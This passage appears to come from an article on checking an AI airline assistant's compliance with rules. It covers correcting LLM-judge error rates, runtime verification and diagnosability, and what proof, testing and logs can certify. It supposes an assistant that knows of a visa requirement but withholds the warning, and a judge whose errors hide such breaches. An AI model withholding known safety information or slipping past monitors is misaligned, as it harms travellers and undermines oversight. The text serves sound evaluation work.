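| Assistant knows | 600 | 30 | 540 | 27 |
| Assistant does not know | 400 | 360 | 40 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 390 | 580 | 63 |

The tester sees only the bottom row. The assistant gave no warning in 63 of the 580 cases with a "Yes", so the breach rate appears to be 10.9%, more than twice the true rate. The query is wrong in only a tenth of cases, but most of its false positives look like breaches because an assistant that doesn't know about a visa almost never gives a warning.

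If the tester knows the query's error rates, there is a way to correct for them. Let s be the rate at which the query returns "Yes" when the assistant knows, and f the rate when it does not. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the share of positive results, p, that one should expect if the true share is θ:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

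Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when one language model judges the output of another.

The tester has to apply the formula twice. For all 1,000 cases, p is 0.58, so θ is (0.58 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6, and the assistant knew in 600 cases. For the 390 cases without a warning, p is 63/390, or about 0.162, so θ is about 0.077, and the assistant knew in 30 of them. The corrected breach rate is 30/600, or 5%.

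When the tester divides one result by the other, s − f cancels, which leaves

breach rate = (63 − 390f)/(580 − 1,000f).

The tester doesn't need to know how often the query misses something the assistant knows, as long as it misses equally often with and without a warning. But the corrected rate is very sensitive to f. It would be 8.2% if the tester believed f was 5%, and 1.0% if the tester believed f was 15%.

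To measure f, the tester needs cases where the assistant certainly doesn't know the answer. Invented places that appear in no training text could work, if the query behaves the same way with real places. If the query returns "Yes" for 10 of 100 invented places, the 95% confidence interval for f is about 4% to 16%, and the corrected breach rate could be between about 0.1% and nearly 9%. If it returns "Yes" for 100 of 1,000, the range for the breach rate narrows to roughly 3.5% to 6.4%, not counting sampling error in the 1,000 test cases themselves.

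*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, meaning the query is barely better than guessing. It also notes that reusing measured error rates for a different model assumes the rates stay the same. The airline would therefore have to measure f again whenever it changed models.

The correction also assumes that error rates are constant across all cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation of its results. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. They measured its error rates on 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704.

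For Rule 2 the assumption is doubtful, because the query and the warning come from the same network. Whatever keeps the assistant from mentioning the visa may also keep it from answering "Yes". Suppose the query returns "Yes" in 540 of the 600 cases in which the assistant knows, but in only 15 of the 30 in which it breaks the rule. The tester sees 51 apparent breaches, and the corrected rate is 2.5%, half the true rate. This error is worse than the earlier one because it makes the assistant look safer than it is.

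A result of zero can mislead for the same reason. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concerns agents that handle transactions for real customers. The language model that judged their conversations caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and it reported no failures in one batch. The paper concludes that such a zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent evidence, such as human labels, of how much the judge misses. If the judge finds a known share s of the breaches, the limit from the earlier calculation rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), which is 15/n when s is 0.2.

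### What a log can settle

Runtime verification is the checking of a system while it runs. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes it in terms of what an observer knows. A monitor reads the observations so far and returns "true" if the observer knows the requirement holds, "false" if the observer knows it does not, and "?" otherwise. If a requirement begins with "always", a log can show that the agent broke it, but a log with no breach usually leaves the verdict at "?", because the agent may still break the requirement later.

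The observer's knowledge, like any other agent's, depends on the set of possible runs. Engineers therefore need a model of the system to build such a monitor. Without one, they have to treat every sequence of events as possible, and the monitor can report only what follows from the observations alone.

The airline has a good model of its search tool. If the log shows that a complete search returned two reservations and the agent then cancelled a reservation without asking the customer, the verdict is "false".

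For Rule 2, the question is whether an auditor reading the log would ever find out about a breach. Bollig calls an event diagnosable if, whenever it happens, the observer eventually knows that it has happened. In one of his examples, a system produces the same visible signal forever, with or without a hidden error, so the error is not diagnosable. In another, a different signal always eventually follows an error, so the error is diagnosable, although there is no limit on how long the observer may have to wait.

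An assistant that is silent because it doesn't know about the visa can leave exactly the same log as one that knows and says nothing. A breach of Rule 2 is then like the error in the first example, and the verdict stays at "?". Sometimes the assistant later provides good evidence that it had the information all along, for example by listing a visa among the traveller's documents when nobody has mentioned one, but this isn't guaranteed to happen.

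The three methods therefore certify different things.

| Method | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No run of the modelled software allows a wrong cancellation | Nothing yet for a language model |
| Testing | The rate of wrong cancellations is below a limit, for cases like those tested | The same for missed warnings, if the query's false-positive rate is known and its errors don't depend on the warning |
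| Log inspection | Whether each logged cancellation had the required evidence | Whether the assistant warned the traveller, but usually not whether it had a duty to |

A proof about Rule 1 can leave out the language model if the software around it blocks every cancellation that lacks the required evidence. The proof then only has to cover a short program and a search tool that engineers wrote, and existing model checkers can handle both.

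Testing is the only one of the three that is much use for Rule 2, and it gives a rate, which can't settle whether the assistant broke the rule in a particular conversation. Suppose an auditor looks into a complaint from a traveller like Mark Pollard, who got no warning. In the example above, if the query returns "Yes", the chance that the assistant broke the rule is 27 in 63, or about 43%. If the query does not return "Yes", the chance is 3 in 327, or about 1%. The auditor could use these figures to decide which complaints to investigate, but even after a "Yes", it is more likely than not that the assistant didn't know.
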